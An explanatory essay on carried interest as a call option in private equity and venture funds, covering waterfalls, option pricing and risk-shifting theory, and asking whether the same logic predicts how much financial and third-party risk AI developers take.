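# Carried interest as a call option, and whether it predicts how much risk AI developers take

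## How fund managers are paid, and the question for AI developers

Carried interest, or carry, is the share of a private investment fund's profits that goes to the fund's manager, typically 20%. Outside investors supply nearly all of the money and bear nearly all of any loss. Finance scholars compare carry to a call option, which pays out when an asset is worth more than a set price and otherwise pays nothing. A call option gains value as the asset's possible outcomes spread further apart, so a manager who earns carry may have a reason to take risks that the investors would not choose. Companies that develop advanced AI also spend outside investors' money, which raises the question of whether the same reasoning predicts how much risk they take.

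### The parties to a fund

A private fund pools money to buy companies, or stakes in companies, that mostly do not trade on a stock exchange. Buyout funds buy established businesses, usually with some borrowed money, and venture capital funds buy stakes in young companies. Nearly all of these funds are limited partnerships. The general partner (GP) is the firm that manages the fund and chooses its investments. The limited partners (LPs) are pension funds, university endowments, insurers and rich individuals. They have no authority over management and can lose no more than they put in, according to *What is Private Equity?*, a primer from the LPs' trade body, the Institutional Limited Partners Association (ILPA).

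LPs commit a sum at the start, and the GP calls for the money as investments come up. Metrick and Yasuda (2007), in *The Economics of Private Equity Funds*, studied the contracts of 238 funds. A typical fund lasts ten years. The GP may buy new companies during the first five years and spends the last five supporting and selling them. Most funds forbid LPs to withdraw early, so an LP who dislikes the GP's choices can do little beyond staying out of the next fund. A successful GP raises a new fund every three to five years.

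The GP receives a yearly fee and carry for this work, and it also invests some of its own money. Robinson and Sensoy (2012), in *Do Private Equity Managers Earn Their Fees?*, summarized the usual terms across 837 funds as "2/20/1", meaning a 2% fee, 20% carry and a 1% stake. The fee has since fallen, averaging 1.6% for buyout funds in 2025, according to Bain's *Global Private Equity Report* (2026). Most funds at first charge the percentage on all the money LPs have committed, including money the GP has not yet called, and the fee usually shrinks after the investment period.

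The GP receives the fee whether the investments do well or badly. Metrick and Yasuda estimated that about 60% of the revenue a GP could expect came from fixed sources such as this fee, so explaining a GP's incentives by carry alone leaves out most of the income. The GP's own stake matters less in proportion, but it is the only part on which the GP loses money alongside the LPs. On a $100 million fund, the median GP has $1 million at risk.

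*The Trillion Dollar Bonus of Private Capital Fund Managers* (Phalippou, 2025) estimated that 12,137 funds launched between 2000 and 2019 had generated more than $1 trillion in carry, about 18% of their investors' profits.

### Hurdle, catch-up and clawback

A GP does not simply take a fifth of every gain. The partnership agreement sets an order of payment, which the industry calls the waterfall. In the median fund of Phalippou's sample, it has four steps:

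1. LPs get back the money they contributed.
2. LPs receive a preferred return, or hurdle, of 8% a year on that money.
3. The GP takes all further proceeds until it holds 20% of the profit so far. This is the catch-up.
4. LPs and the GP split whatever remains, 80 to 20.

If a fund invests $100 million on one day and sells everything exactly a year later, the proceeds, excluding fees and the GP's own stake, are divided as follows (in millions of dollars).

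| Sale proceeds | LPs receive | GP's carry |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 108 | 108 | 0 |
| 109 | 108 | 1 |
| 110 | 108 | 2 |
| 120 | 116 | 4 |
| 150 | 140 | 10 |

Every dollar of proceeds between $108 million and $110 million goes to the GP. Above $110 million, the GP receives a fifth of all profit, just as it would without a hurdle. A hurdle with a full catch-up therefore doesn't reduce the carry on a fund that comfortably clears it. ILPA (2019) would prefer a "hard hurdle", under which the GP earns carry only on profit above the preferred return. At proceeds of $120 million, that would cut the carry from $4 million to $2.4 million. Only two funds in Metrick and Yasuda's sample had such terms, with a hurdle but no catch-up.

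Venture capital funds, the type of fund most similar to the early backers of AI companies, depart from this pattern. Fewer than half of those in Metrick and Yasuda's sample had a hurdle, compared with 93% of buyout funds. Many instead have tiered carry, in which the GP's share of profits rises with the fund's returns. In 2022, 59% of the venture funds in Cambridge Associates' *Private Investment Fund Terms*, a review by an investment adviser, had tiered carry. The GP's share typically rose to 25% or 30% once the fund had returned a set multiple of the LPs' money, most often two, two and a half or three times.

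The timing of carry also differs between funds. Under a whole-fund waterfall, the GP waits until LPs have recovered all their contributions and the preferred return. Under a deal-by-deal waterfall, it can collect after each profitable sale. Suppose a fund puts $50 million into each of two companies. The first sells after a year for $80 million, a profit of $30 million, and the second later fails completely. A deal-by-deal GP takes $6 million of carry from the first sale. The fund as a whole has then lost $20 million, so the GP is owed no carry. A clawback obliges it to return the $6 million, which a whole-fund GP would never have received.

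Cambridge Associates found deal-by-deal terms in 22% of funds in 2022, and clawbacks in all but 2% of the funds it reviewed from 2018 to 2022. Clawbacks can be hard to collect because the GP's partners may have already spent the money or paid tax on it. ILPA therefore regards the whole-fund model as best practice. If a GP insists on deal-by-deal carry, ILPA asks for at least 30% of the carry to be held in escrow, and for clawbacks to be repaid within two years with no deduction for tax.

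Even a clawback that works perfectly only brings the GP's carry back to zero. The GP does not pay the LPs a fifth of their $20 million loss. A loss in one fund also does not reduce the carry on another. In Phalippou's example, an investor puts $25 into funds that lose everything and $75 into funds that double. The GPs of the winning funds collect $15 and the investor makes $35, so carry comes to 43% of the investor's profit instead of 20%. But only 2.4% of the LPs in Phalippou's data paid an effective rate above 25% or had paid carry despite an overall loss.

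### Call options, convex payoffs and limited liability

A call option on a share with a strike price of $100 pays $30 if the share is worth $130 when the option expires, and nothing if it is worth $70 or $7. If V is the asset's value and K is the strike price, the payoff is the larger of V − K and zero. *Carried Interest and Performance Fee Incentives*, a guide by the valuation firm Stout, applies this to carry by setting the strike at the LPs' contributions plus their accumulated preferred return, which would be $108 million in the table above. Metrick and Yasuda describe carry as "like a fractional call option" because the GP gets only 20% of the gain. The catch-up makes the comparison slightly less exact, because the GP gets all of the gain over a short range of fund values.

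A convex payoff is one whose slope rises as the asset's value rises. A call's payoff is convex because it is flat below the strike and rises above it. Suppose the GP of the $100 million fund must choose between a safe plan that yields $110 million and a gamble that yields $70 million or $150 million with equal chances. Both yield $110 million on average. The GP earns $2 million of carry from the safe plan, but either nothing or $10 million from the gamble, which averages $5 million. The gamble lowers the LPs' average from $108 million to $105 million, so the GP's extra $3 million comes from them.

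The GP no longer gains from gambling if the fund is worth enough to begin with. If the safe plan yields $150 million and the gamble yields $120 million or $180 million, average carry is $10 million under both plans. The option is then far "in the money", well above its strike, and the GP's position is close to that of someone who owns a fifth of the profits.

Limited liability is a legal rule that protects company owners in general as well as LPs. Suppose investors put $10 million into a company that grows to hold $50 million in assets, and a court then orders it to pay $80 million to people it has injured. The company can pay only $50 million, so the injured go without the remaining $30 million. The investors lose their $10 million and any gain they had hoped for. Their payoff has a floor, as carry does, but they can lose everything they invested, whereas carry can't fall below zero.

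### The question for AI developers

Outsiders have now entrusted very large sums to AI developers. On 18 November 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, priced its initial public offering of 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was reported earlier that month to have raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026). Much of this money is for computing power. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, compared with the $131 billion it had before the offering.

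If a GP's payoff encourages risk, should we expect the same of these companies? One quick argument for yes is that their investors share the upside but not the downside, but this claim can be read in two ways and only one is true.

The statement is false if it refers to the investors' own money. Someone who bought 1,000 Anthropic shares in the offering paid $83,000 and will lose all of it if the shares become worthless. Each dollar of decline below the purchase price costs that shareholder a dollar. ACG's *Life Cycle of Private Equity*, a trade association's guide, warns private equity investors that they too face "partial or total loss". Outside shareholders are therefore in roughly the same position as LPs. The first place to look for the GP's payoff inside an AI company is among people who received their claim on its gains for their work, without paying cash for it.

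The other reading concerns harm to third parties, who have no contract with the developer and no share in it. On this reading, the sentence is correct as a general rule, because the same shareholder loses at most $83,000 however much damage the company does. In its prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic tells investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident.

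Limited liability protects the owners of a chemical plant in the same way, so this reading distinguishes AI developers only by the size of the harm they might cause. It also has little to do with carry, because LPs agree to a GP's terms in advance and can bargain for a hurdle or a clawback, while a stranger injured by an AI system has had no chance to negotiate.

The two readings correspond to two kinds of risk. Financial risk here means the spread of possible values of the developer, and third-party harm means damage to outsiders. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the prospectus covers the first at great length and the second only where it might become a cost to the company. Chakravorti's own list of AI harms includes harms to people like a Kenyan worker whose job was to label toxic content. Such harm may not affect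 a developer's share price.

A payoff may encourage one kind of risk, to the company's value or to outsiders, without encouraging the other. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion stakes half its value on an unproven data centre design, and is equally likely to end up worth $50 billion or $150 billion. Ordinary shareholders gain nothing on average, but the holder of a call option on the whole company with a strike price of $100 billion gains $25 billion on average. Outsiders are no worse off. Now suppose the developer instead skips a safety test, which saves $1 billion but adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that does $10 trillion of damage and wipes out the company. Shareholders gain about $0.9 billion on average, even without option-like pay, while outsiders bear an expected loss of nearly $10 billion that the company could not cover.

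A decision can lower a developer's financial risk while raising the risk of harm to third parties. For example, a developer short of cash might release a model before testing is complete because the revenue would improve its chances of survival.

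## Pricing carried interest as a call option

How strongly carry rewards financial risk depends on the shape of the GP's payoff and where the fund stands relative to its hurdle. A short formula describes the shape, and option-pricing theory then gives carry a dollar value before the fund's outcome is known.

### The carry formula

Let I be the money that LPs contribute, h the yearly hurdle rate and T the number of years until the fund sells its investments. The GP earns nothing until LPs have received

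H = I × (1 + h)^T

If V is the fund's final value and the contract has no catch-up, then

carry = 20% × max(V − H, 0)

This is a fifth of a call option with strike price H.

A full catch-up ends once the GP holds a fifth of all profit. That happens at the value U where V − H equals 20% × (V − I), which gives U = I + (H − I) / 0.8. The payoff then has three pieces:

| Final value of the fund | Carry | GP's share of the next dollar |
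|---|---|---|
| Up to H | 0 | 0% |
| H to U | V − H | 100% |
| Above U | 20% × (V − I) | 20% |

For a $100 million fund with an 8% hurdle that sells everything after five years, H is $146.9 million and U is $158.7 million. Suppose the GP can choose between a guaranteed $150 million and a gamble that is equally likely to return $60 million or $240 million.

| | Certain 150 | Gamble: 60 | Gamble: 240 | Gamble: average |
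|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP's carry | 3.1 | 0 | 28 | 14 |
| LPs receive | 146.9 | 60 | 212 | 136 |

The gamble leaves the fund's expected value at $150 million, but it raises the GP's expected carry by $10.9 million and lowers the LPs' expected receipts by the same amount.

The hurdle makes this gamble more tempting, although it is meant to protect LPs. It takes away most of the GP's carry on the safe plan but none on the gamble's lucky outcome. Without a hurdle, the GP would earn $10 million from the safe plan and an average of $14 million from the gamble, only $4 million more.

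### The kink at the end of the catch-up

The payoff is concave at the point where the catch-up ends, because the GP's share of the next dollar of profit drops from 100% to 20%. At that point, a small gamble that leaves the fund's expected profit unchanged lowers the GP's expected carry.

Suppose the fund is certain to finish at $158.7 million, which earns the GP $11.7 million. A gamble that adds or subtracts $10 million with equal chances would leave carry at $13.7 million or $1.7 million, an average of $7.7 million. The GP would lose $4 million on average, and the LPs would gain it. The incentive is reversed at the hurdle. A GP whose fund is certain to finish at $146.9 million earns nothing, and the same gamble would earn it $5 million on average.

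Past the catch-up, the GP receives a fifth of the fund's total profit. If the fund's value then falls to between $100 million and $158.7 million, the GP receives less than a fifth of the profit. If it falls below $100 million, the GP receives nothing but doesn't have to cover any of the loss. A GP past the catch-up therefore gains from a fair gamble (one that leaves the fund's average value unchanged) only if the gamble could cost the LPs some of their original money.

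Many funds finish in this range. The median fund in Phalippou's sample returned $1.53 for every dollar that LPs paid in, and the average fund held its investments for about four years. An 8% hurdle over four years requires $1.36 per dollar, so a fund with those figures would have completed its catch-up. Its GP could not have known this when choosing the investments.

Some contracts make the kink smaller. Real estate funds typically give the GP 50% to 80% of the proceeds during the catch-up instead of all of them. At 80%, the catch-up in the example would end at $162.6 million, and the GP's share of each additional dollar would then fall from 80% to 20%.

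Sorensen, Wang and Yang (2013), in *Valuing Private Equity*, express the whole payoff as a combination of options. With a full catch-up, the GP in effect owns one call with strike H and has sold 0.8 of a call with strike U. A wider range of outcomes makes both calls more valuable, so the GP gains on the call it owns and loses on the one it has sold. Which effect is stronger depends on the fund's value relative to H and U.

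### What changes the option's value

The standard tool for pricing a call is the Black-Scholes formula. It needs the asset's value today (A), the strike price (K), the time to expiry (T), the risk-free interest rate (r) and the asset's volatility (σ), which is the standard deviation of its yearly returns:

call = A × N(d1) − K × e^(−rT) × N(d2)

d2 = [ln(A/K) + (r − σ²/2) × T] / (σ√T), and d1 = d2 + σ√T

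N is the cumulative normal distribution. N(d2) is the risk-adjusted probability that the asset finishes above the strike price, so the second term is the expected cost of paying the strike price, in today's money. The first term is the value today of receiving the asset in those cases.

The table below applies the formula to the $100 million fund, ignoring fees. The base case uses a risk-free rate of 5% and a volatility of 25%, the values that Sorensen and colleagues chose for a portfolio of buyouts. Each of the other rows changes one assumption.

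| Case | Value of carry today ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Five years, 8% hurdle, full catch-up | 5.4 |
| Volatility of 50% | 9.4 |
| Ten years | 7.3 |
| No hurdle | 6.5 |
| Hurdle without a catch-up | 3.4 |

Volatility has the largest effect on the value of carry. Choi, Metrick and Yasuda found the same when they simulated more realistic funds in *A Model of Private Equity Fund Compensation* (2011). When they raised the volatility of each company in a buyout fund from 30% to 90%, the value of carry rose from $2.65 to $7.20 per $100 of committed capital. In a venture fund, raising volatility from 60% to 120% increased the value from $6.78 to $9.55. The gain tapers off because carry can never be worth more than a fifth of the fund.

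A GP can also make its fund more volatile by investing in fewer companies, even if they are no riskier. Metrick and Yasuda estimated that carry on a buyout fund without a hurdle is worth $5.88 per $100 with 11 investments and $7.20 with five. Choosing companies whose fortunes move together has a similar effect, because gains at one are less likely to offset losses at another.

More time widens the range of outcomes, but it also lets the hurdle compound. In the table, doubling the holding period adds only $1.9 million. Choi and colleagues modelled the usual venture fund, which has no hurdle. When they cut the yearly chance that a company would be sold from 20% to 10%, carry rose from $8.67 to $11.43.

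The hurdle costs the GP fairly little when a catch-up follows it. Metrick and Yasuda put the loss at $0.71 per $100 for a buyout fund and $0.34 for a venture fund. The catch-up matters more, raising the value of carry by 63% at an 8% hurdle in the model that CFA Institute's *Valuing a Private Equity Carried Interest as a Call Option* (2018) summarizes. The last row of the table implies about 60%.

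Leverage, or borrowed money, concentrates a company's gains and losses on its owners because lenders are paid first. Sorensen and colleagues compared a fund without debt to one with three dollars of debt for every dollar of the fund's own money. For a GP with no skill, the debt raised the value of carry from $5.73 to $15.91 per $100 invested. That whole gain came from the LPs, whose stake fell in value from $74.60 to $64.42.

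Debt can still benefit LPs if the GP is skilled, because it lets the GP apply that skill to more assets. When the GP could add 1% a year, the same borrowing raised the LPs' interest from $83.65 to $100 and carry from $7.19 to $22.97.

Choi and colleagues found the opposite effect on carry, which fell from $5.16 to $4.80 when they increased debt from one dollar per dollar of equity to four. Their result differs because they held the volatility of the fund's equity at 60%, so extra debt did not add risk. It only increased the fees that buyout GPs charge the companies they own, and those fees reduce the profit on which the GP earns carry.

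### Adjusting for skill and illiquidity

Black-Scholes prices an option at the cost of reproducing its payoff, which a trader does by holding the right amount of the underlying asset and continually adjusting that holding with borrowed money. Nobody can trade stakes in private companies this way. The formula also does not account for a manager's skill, because it assumes that every asset earns the risk-free rate once investors have allowed for its risk.

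Sorensen and colleagues model a GP's skill as alpha, the yearly return beyond what market risk explains. In the formula, A becomes A × e^(αT), and r + α replaces r inside d2. Without debt, raising alpha from zero to 3% nearly doubles the value of carry, from $5.73 to $10.98. A high value of carry is therefore weak evidence that a contract rewards gambling, since part of that value may be payment for skill.

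Illiquidity requires a larger change. LPs can hedge the part of a fund's risk that moves with the stock market, but they must bear the rest for years. Sorensen and colleagues subtract a cost for this, which grows with the LP's risk aversion and with the square of the risk it cannot hedge. In their main case, the fund has three dollars of debt per dollar of equity and the LP is moderately risk-averse. The GP must then produce an alpha of 2.06% a year for the LP to break even. That alpha adds $91.45 of value per $100 invested, of which management fees absorb $19.67, carry $31.30 and the cost of illiquidity $40.48.

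This adjustment applies only to the LPs. The values for carry assume a holder who can spread risk widely, and Metrick and Yasuda warn that GPs cannot do so. Partners with much of their wealth tied up in one fund would value their carry below the modelled figure, and might turn down a gamble that raises that figure.

### Metrick and Yasuda's simulation

A real fund buys and sells many companies at different times, so its carry is an option on a changing basket of assets. No simple formula prices such an option exactly. Metrick and Yasuda instead simulated the revenue that each contract would produce. One of the world's largest private equity investors gave them the terms of 94 venture funds and 144 buyout funds raised between 1992 and 2006. Their method has five steps:

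1. Enter the contract's terms and guess the starting value of the fund's companies.
2. Draw a random sale date for each company, with a 20% chance of sale each year, and a random path for its value until then.
3. Divide the proceeds between the GP and the LPs as the contract requires, and discount them at the risk-free rate.
4. Repeat this 100,000 times and take the average.
5. Adjust the starting value and run the trials again, until the LPs' average receipts equal their costs.

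The discounting in step 3 is part of risk-neutral pricing, in which every asset grows at the risk-free rate on average. *An Option-Pricing Framework for the Valuation of Fund Management Compensation* (Buchner, Mohamed and Wagner, 2012) values the variable part of GPs' pay in the same way. Step 5 relies on the assumption that GPs have scarce skills and keep everything they earn from those skills, so we can't use the results to judge whether LPs get a good deal.

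Most of the inputs come from data. The 90% volatility for venture investments comes from an earlier estimate based on venture deals, and the 60% for buyouts comes from small public companies. But Metrick and Yasuda assumed without evidence that the returns of any two venture investments have a correlation of 50%. Choi and colleagues later varied this correlation and found that carry on a venture fund ranged from $7.93 per $100 at 30% to $9.42 at 70%.

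The average results, as present values per $100 of committed capital, were:

| | Venture funds | Buyout funds |
|---|---|---|
| Management fees | $14.80 | $10.35 |
| Fees for buying companies | – | $1.87 |
| Carry | $8.98 | $5.41 |
| Fees for monitoring and selling companies | – | $2.13 |
| Total | $23.78 | $19.76 |

Venture GPs expect more carry per dollar because their investments are more volatile and more correlated with each other. The first two rows are fixed revenue, which makes up about 62% of the total in both groups. Metrick and Yasuda put the fixed share at about two-thirds in the version of the study published in 2010, which covers funds raised from 1993.

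This share is sensitive to assumptions about debt. Sorensen and colleagues also get two-thirds for a fund without borrowing, when LPs just break even before any cost of illiquidity. With three dollars of debt per dollar of equity, the fixed share in the equivalent break-even case falls to 46%, because the fee stays the same while carry more than doubles.

### Fees, the GP's own stake and clawbacks

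To see the GP's whole payoff, return to the $100 million fund and add the usual fee and stake. Suppose LPs pay a separate fee of $2 million a year for five years, and the GP invests $1 million of its own alongside them, on which it owes no carry. Its receipts, in millions of dollars, would be:

| Fund's final value | Fee | Own stake | Carry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 0.6 | 0 | 10.6 |
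| 150 | 10 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 14.6 |
| 240 | 10 | 2.4 | 28 | 40.4 |

The fee is the same in every row, so it does not affect the choice between the safe plan and the gamble, but it means the GP collects $10.6 million even when LPs lose $40 million of their investment. After such a loss, the GP may struggle to raise another fund and earn fees on it, but this contract does not include that penalty.

Fees also raise the strike price slightly, because LPs usually recover them before the GP earns carry. In Sorensen and colleagues' ten-year fund, LPs commit $125 million, and $25 million of it goes to fees. LPs must receive about $261 million before carry begins, and about $38 million of that repays the fees plus the preferred return on them. The effect on carry is small. Without debt, raising the yearly fee from 1.5% to 2.5% lowers the value of carry from $10.67 to $9.58 per $100 invested.

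The GP can lose at most $0.4 million of its own stake here. The stake is worth $1.5 million on average whether or not the GP gambles, so it discourages a fair gamble only if the GP dislikes risk. It discourages a gamble more when the gamble lowers the fund's average value. Suppose the lucky outcome were $220 million instead of $240 million, which lowers the fund's average to $140 million. Compared with the safe plan, the GP's stake would lose $0.1 million on average, but its carry would rise by $8.9 million. The GP would need to invest about $89 million of its own money for the two to cancel out.

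Clawbacks affect the payoff when the GP collects carry before the fund's final result is known. Choi and colleagues compared three venture funds that all pay 20% carry but differ in when they pay it. Carry is worth $8.61 per $100 if LPs must first recover all the capital they committed, and $8.67 if they must recover only what they have contributed so far.

The third fund uses a fair-value test, as did about a fifth of venture funds in a 2007 survey. The GP can take carry once LPs have recovered the cost of the companies already sold or written off, plus a share of the fees, as long as the unsold companies are worth at least 120% of what they cost. Carry in this fund is worth $9.42. If the interest rate is zero, carry is worth $8.49 in all three funds, so the advantage comes entirely from receiving the money sooner.

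GPs estimate the value of unsold companies themselves, so LPs worry that a fair-value test would lead GPs to exaggerate. In the simulations, overstating those values by 50% raised a GP's carry only from $9.42 to $9.51, because the clawback later recovered most of the excess.

These results assume that the GP repays every dollar it owes. If it repaid nothing, carry under the fair-value test would be worth $10.25. A failed clawback matters most under deal-by-deal terms, where a GP that never repays holds a separate option on each company. Together, those options are worth at least as much as a single option on the whole portfolio, because one company's losses no longer reduce the carry on another's gains.

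## From a one-sided payoff to a taste for risk

We can't predict what a GP will do from the value of carry as an option alone. A GP who dislikes risk may turn down a gamble that makes the option more valuable, and investors who expect the gamble may demand different terms. Economists have analyzed both possibilities, first in ordinary companies whose owners spend other people's money.

### Selling shares and borrowing

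In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) argued that how an owner-manager behaves after raising money from outsiders depends on whether they sold shares or borrowed.

Selling shares makes waste cheaper for the owner, because the other shareholders bear part of the cost. An owner who keeps 95% of the stock bears only 95 cents of each dollar the company spends on a grander office, and will keep spending until another dollar of luxury is worth just 95 cents to them. Jensen and Meckling thought that lost effort was probably a bigger problem than luxuries. An owner with a smaller share gains less from finding profitable new ventures, and may avoid them because they involve hard work and unfamiliar technology.

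None of this gives the owner a taste for risk. An owner with 60% of the shares gains or loses 60 cents for each dollar the company gains or loses, so a fair gamble leaves the owner's expected wealth unchanged.

Borrowing does create a taste for risk. Jensen and Meckling observed that nobody would lend $100 million to a company whose owner had invested $10,000, because the owner would pursue projects with enormous payoffs and little chance of success. The owner would be like someone playing poker with borrowed money who can lose only a small stake.

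Suppose a company owes lenders 80 and must choose between a project that yields 100 for certain and one that is equally likely to yield 20 or 180.

| | Sure 100 | Gamble: 20 | Gamble: 180 | Gamble: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders receive | 80 | 20 | 80 | 50 |
| Shareholders receive | 20 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

The company is worth 100 on average in both cases, but the gamble moves 30 from the lenders to the shareholders. Economists call this asset substitution, or risk-shifting.

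Shareholders can gain even from a gamble that wastes money. If the lucky outcome is 150 instead of 180, the company is worth only 85 on average. The lenders still expect 50, which is 30 less than they would get from the safe project. The shareholders expect 35, a gain of 15, and the other 15 that the lenders lose goes to no one. In this example, shareholders prefer the gamble whenever the lucky outcome exceeds 120, even though the company's average value could be almost as low as 70.

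Eugene Fama and Merton Miller published a similar numerical example in 1972, but they thought such conflicts were probably unimportant in practice, since most investments that raise a company's value help shareholders and lenders alike. Jensen and Meckling replied that only evidence could settle how important the conflict was.

### Equity as a call option

In the table, shareholders receive the larger of V − 80 and zero, where V is the company's final value. That is the payoff of a call option with a strike price of 80. When the debt falls due, shareholders can pay it and keep the company, or default and leave it to the lenders. Jensen and Meckling took this idea from Fischer Black and Myron Scholes, who published their option formula in 1973. They also used Robert Merton's result that such a call gains value as the variance of the company's outcomes rises.

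The Black-Scholes formula shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the company's assets are worth 100 today, its debt of 80 is due in five years and the risk-free rate is 5%. Increasing the volatility of the assets from 25% to 50% raises the value of the shares from 42.5 to 55.9 and lowers the value of the debt from 57.5 to 44.1. These figures assume the assets are worth 100 whatever the company owes. Jensen and Meckling warned that the formula is no longer strictly correct if debt leads the owner to choose worse projects, because the value of the assets then depends on the debt.

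Any fixed bill that must be paid before shareholders receive anything can act like debt, including payments for the computing power that AI developers have promised to buy. In a private fund, the hurdle acts like debt. But LPs keep most of the gain when a gamble succeeds, while a lender receives nothing extra, so the conflict between a GP and its LPs is milder than the one between shareholders and lenders.

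### Who pays for the risk

The lenders in the example lose 30 because they expected the safe project and got the gamble. Jensen and Meckling argued that lenders would not make this mistake for long. Lenders who expect the gamble and cannot prevent it will pay only 50 for a promise of 80. The owner then has 50 in cash and shares worth 50 on average. The total is 100, the same as if the owner had sold the debt for 80 and kept to the safe project.

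If the gamble wastes money, the owner pays for the waste in advance. With the gamble that yields 20 or 150, lenders again pay 50 and the shares are worth 35, so the owner has 85. If the lenders could trust the owner to choose the safe project, the owner would have 100. The difference of 15 is an agency cost, a loss that arises because one person makes decisions for another.

The same reasoning applies to shares. Suppose an owner sells 40% of a company worth 100 to outsiders, who expect the owner's luxuries to reduce its value to 90. They will pay 36. The owner's remaining shares will be worth 54. With the 36, the owner has 90, and so bears the whole loss of 10, though the luxuries are some compensation.

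Lenders don't stop the gamble by charging for it in advance. After selling the debt for 50, the owner still expects 35 from the gamble but only 20 from the safe project. A higher charge can even strengthen the temptation. To raise the full 80 from lenders who expect the gamble, the owner would have to promise them 140, because half the time they would collect only 20, and the safe project would then leave the owner with nothing.

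The owner therefore has a reason to give up some freedom before borrowing. Suppose the owner could guarantee the safe project at a cost of 6 to the company. The owner would then have 94 in total, compared with 85 with no protection. A covenant in the loan contract could instead let the lenders block the gamble. Watching the company closely enough to use the covenant would cost the lenders 4, so they would pay 76 for the debt, and the owner would have 96. Jensen and Meckling define agency costs as the sum of the outsiders' spending on monitoring, the insider's spending on guarantees (bonding), and the remaining loss.

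Some loss nearly always remains. Bond covenants commonly restrict dividends and further borrowing, but a covenant that ruled out every risky choice would have to cover most of the company's operations, and lenders would almost have to run the company themselves.

LPs who expect a GP to gamble can likewise ask for a lower fee or refuse to invest, so a risky fund is not proof that its GP has cheated anyone.

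### Managers who dislike risk

In *Compensation, Incentives, and the Duality of Risk Aversion and Riskiness* (2004), Stephen Ross showed how a manager's own dislike of risk combines with the shape of the manager's pay. Let V be the value of the company or fund, f(V) the wealth it gives the manager, and A(w) the manager's own aversion to risk at wealth w. The manager's aversion to risk in V is then

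A(f(V)) × f′(V) − f″(V) / f′(V)

Here f′ is the slope of the payoff and f″ is its curvature. Convex pay has positive curvature, so the second term reduces risk aversion. The option argument relies on this effect. But a steep slope increases risk aversion, because each dollar the company gains or loses then changes the manager's wealth more. Pay also makes the manager richer or poorer, and people's risk aversion usually changes with their wealth.

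Ross proved that no pay schedule makes every manager more willing to take risks. Any schedule other than outright ownership of the asset changes the manager's wealth in at least some outcomes, and there could always be a manager who is much more risk-averse at the new level of wealth than at the old one.

An example shows the effects of slope and curvature. A manager has $1 million in savings and an option that pays 5% of a company's value above $100 million. The manager has logarithmic utility, a standard way to model moderate dislike of risk. To this manager, a 50% chance of each of two levels of wealth is worth the same as having the square root of their product for sure. The amounts below are in millions of dollars.

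| Company's value if safe | Fair gamble | Manager's wealth if safe | Manager's wealth after gamble | Certain amount equal to the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 or 140 | 1 | 1 or 3 | 1.73 |
| 140 | 100 or 180 | 3 | 1 or 5 | 2.24 |

The manager accepts the gamble at $100 million, where there is nothing to lose, but rejects one of the same size at $140 million. At that value the option is in the money and would stay there even if the gamble failed, so its payoff is a straight line over this range and only the slope matters. The gamble is equivalent to a loss of about $760,000 for the manager with the option, compared with about $55,000 if the manager instead held ordinary shares worth $2 million at the safe value.

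These results depend on which gambles are available. Carpenter (2000), in *Does Option Compensation Increase Managerial Risk Appetite?*, studied a risk-averse manager who can choose any level of risk and change it over time. The manager's best strategy leaves the option either far in the money or far out of it. Outcomes near the strike use up a lot of the fund's value but pay the manager almost nothing, so the manager does better by letting the fund fail completely in some cases in exchange for a larger payoff in the others.

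For the manager in the table, Carpenter's method puts the boundary at about $191 million, almost twice the strike price. If the company's safe value is below that, the manager will accept a fair gamble between $191 million and nothing. At $140 million, for example, the manager turned down a gamble between $100 million and $180 million, but would prefer a 73% chance of $191 million and a 27% chance of nothing to the safe plan. Above $191 million, no fair gamble is attractive. Doubling the option to 10% of the gain lowers the boundary to about $172 million, which fits Carpenter's finding that managers with more options choose less volatility.

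*Managerial Risk Incentives*, a set of lecture notes, describes how the strategy in Carpenter's model changes with the fund's value. As that value approaches zero, the fund's volatility rises without limit. When the fund is worth far more than the strike, the manager invests much as they would invest their own money. Near the date on which the option pays out, a manager whose option is in the money may take even less risk than that, to offset the option's steep slope. These results also depend on the manager being unable to hedge. A manager who could sell the option's payoff to someone else would have no reason for caution and would make the option as valuable as possible.

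### Managers with a long future

Carpenter's option pays out once, on a fixed date. Hedge fund managers typically earn a share of profits only when the fund exceeds its previous peak, the high-water mark. This resembles a series of call options, because each new peak earns the manager a fee and raises the strike price of the next option.

*High-water marks* (Panageas and Westerfield, 2009) studies managers who have this contract with no fixed end. Even managers who are indifferent to risk put only a constant fraction of the fund into risky assets. The same managers would take unlimited risk if they had a single option with an expiry date and no other reason for caution. The paper concludes that option-like pay encourages risk-seeking only when combined with a finite horizon.

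Once a fund is below its high-water mark, further losses reduce what the manager can expect to earn only if the contract continues. Suppose the mark is $100 million. On the last day of a contract, a fund worth $80 million and one worth $40 million both pay the manager nothing. If the contract continues, the first fund needs a gain of 25% before it pays another fee, while the second needs 150%.

This restraint depends on whether investors would dismiss the manager and what the manager could do next. Drechsler (2014), in *Risk Choice under High-Water Marks*, found that losses make a manager more cautious if investors dismiss managers quickly, outside prospects are poor or management fees are high. Otherwise, losses make the manager gamble. In the notation of *Managerial Risk Incentives*, slightly simplified, the fraction of the fund in risky assets is

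c × (X − D) / X

X is the fund's value divided by its high-water mark, c is a constant and D depends on the manager's circumstances. Panageas and Westerfield's result is the special case D = 0. If investors dismiss the manager when the fund falls to half its peak, and the manager has poor prospects elsewhere, then D is 0.5. The manager then cuts that fraction by a third when the fund is 25% below its peak, and by two-thirds when it is 40% below. If the manager has good prospects elsewhere and investors are slow to act, D can be negative, and the fraction rises as the fund falls.

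In Drechsler's model, management fees encourage caution because a dismissed manager loses them. *Hedge fund fee structure and risk exposure* finds instead that they encourage risk, because they insure the manager against poor returns. Its main model does not include dismissal after losses, which probably explains the difference, since a fee only restrains a manager who could lose it by taking risks.

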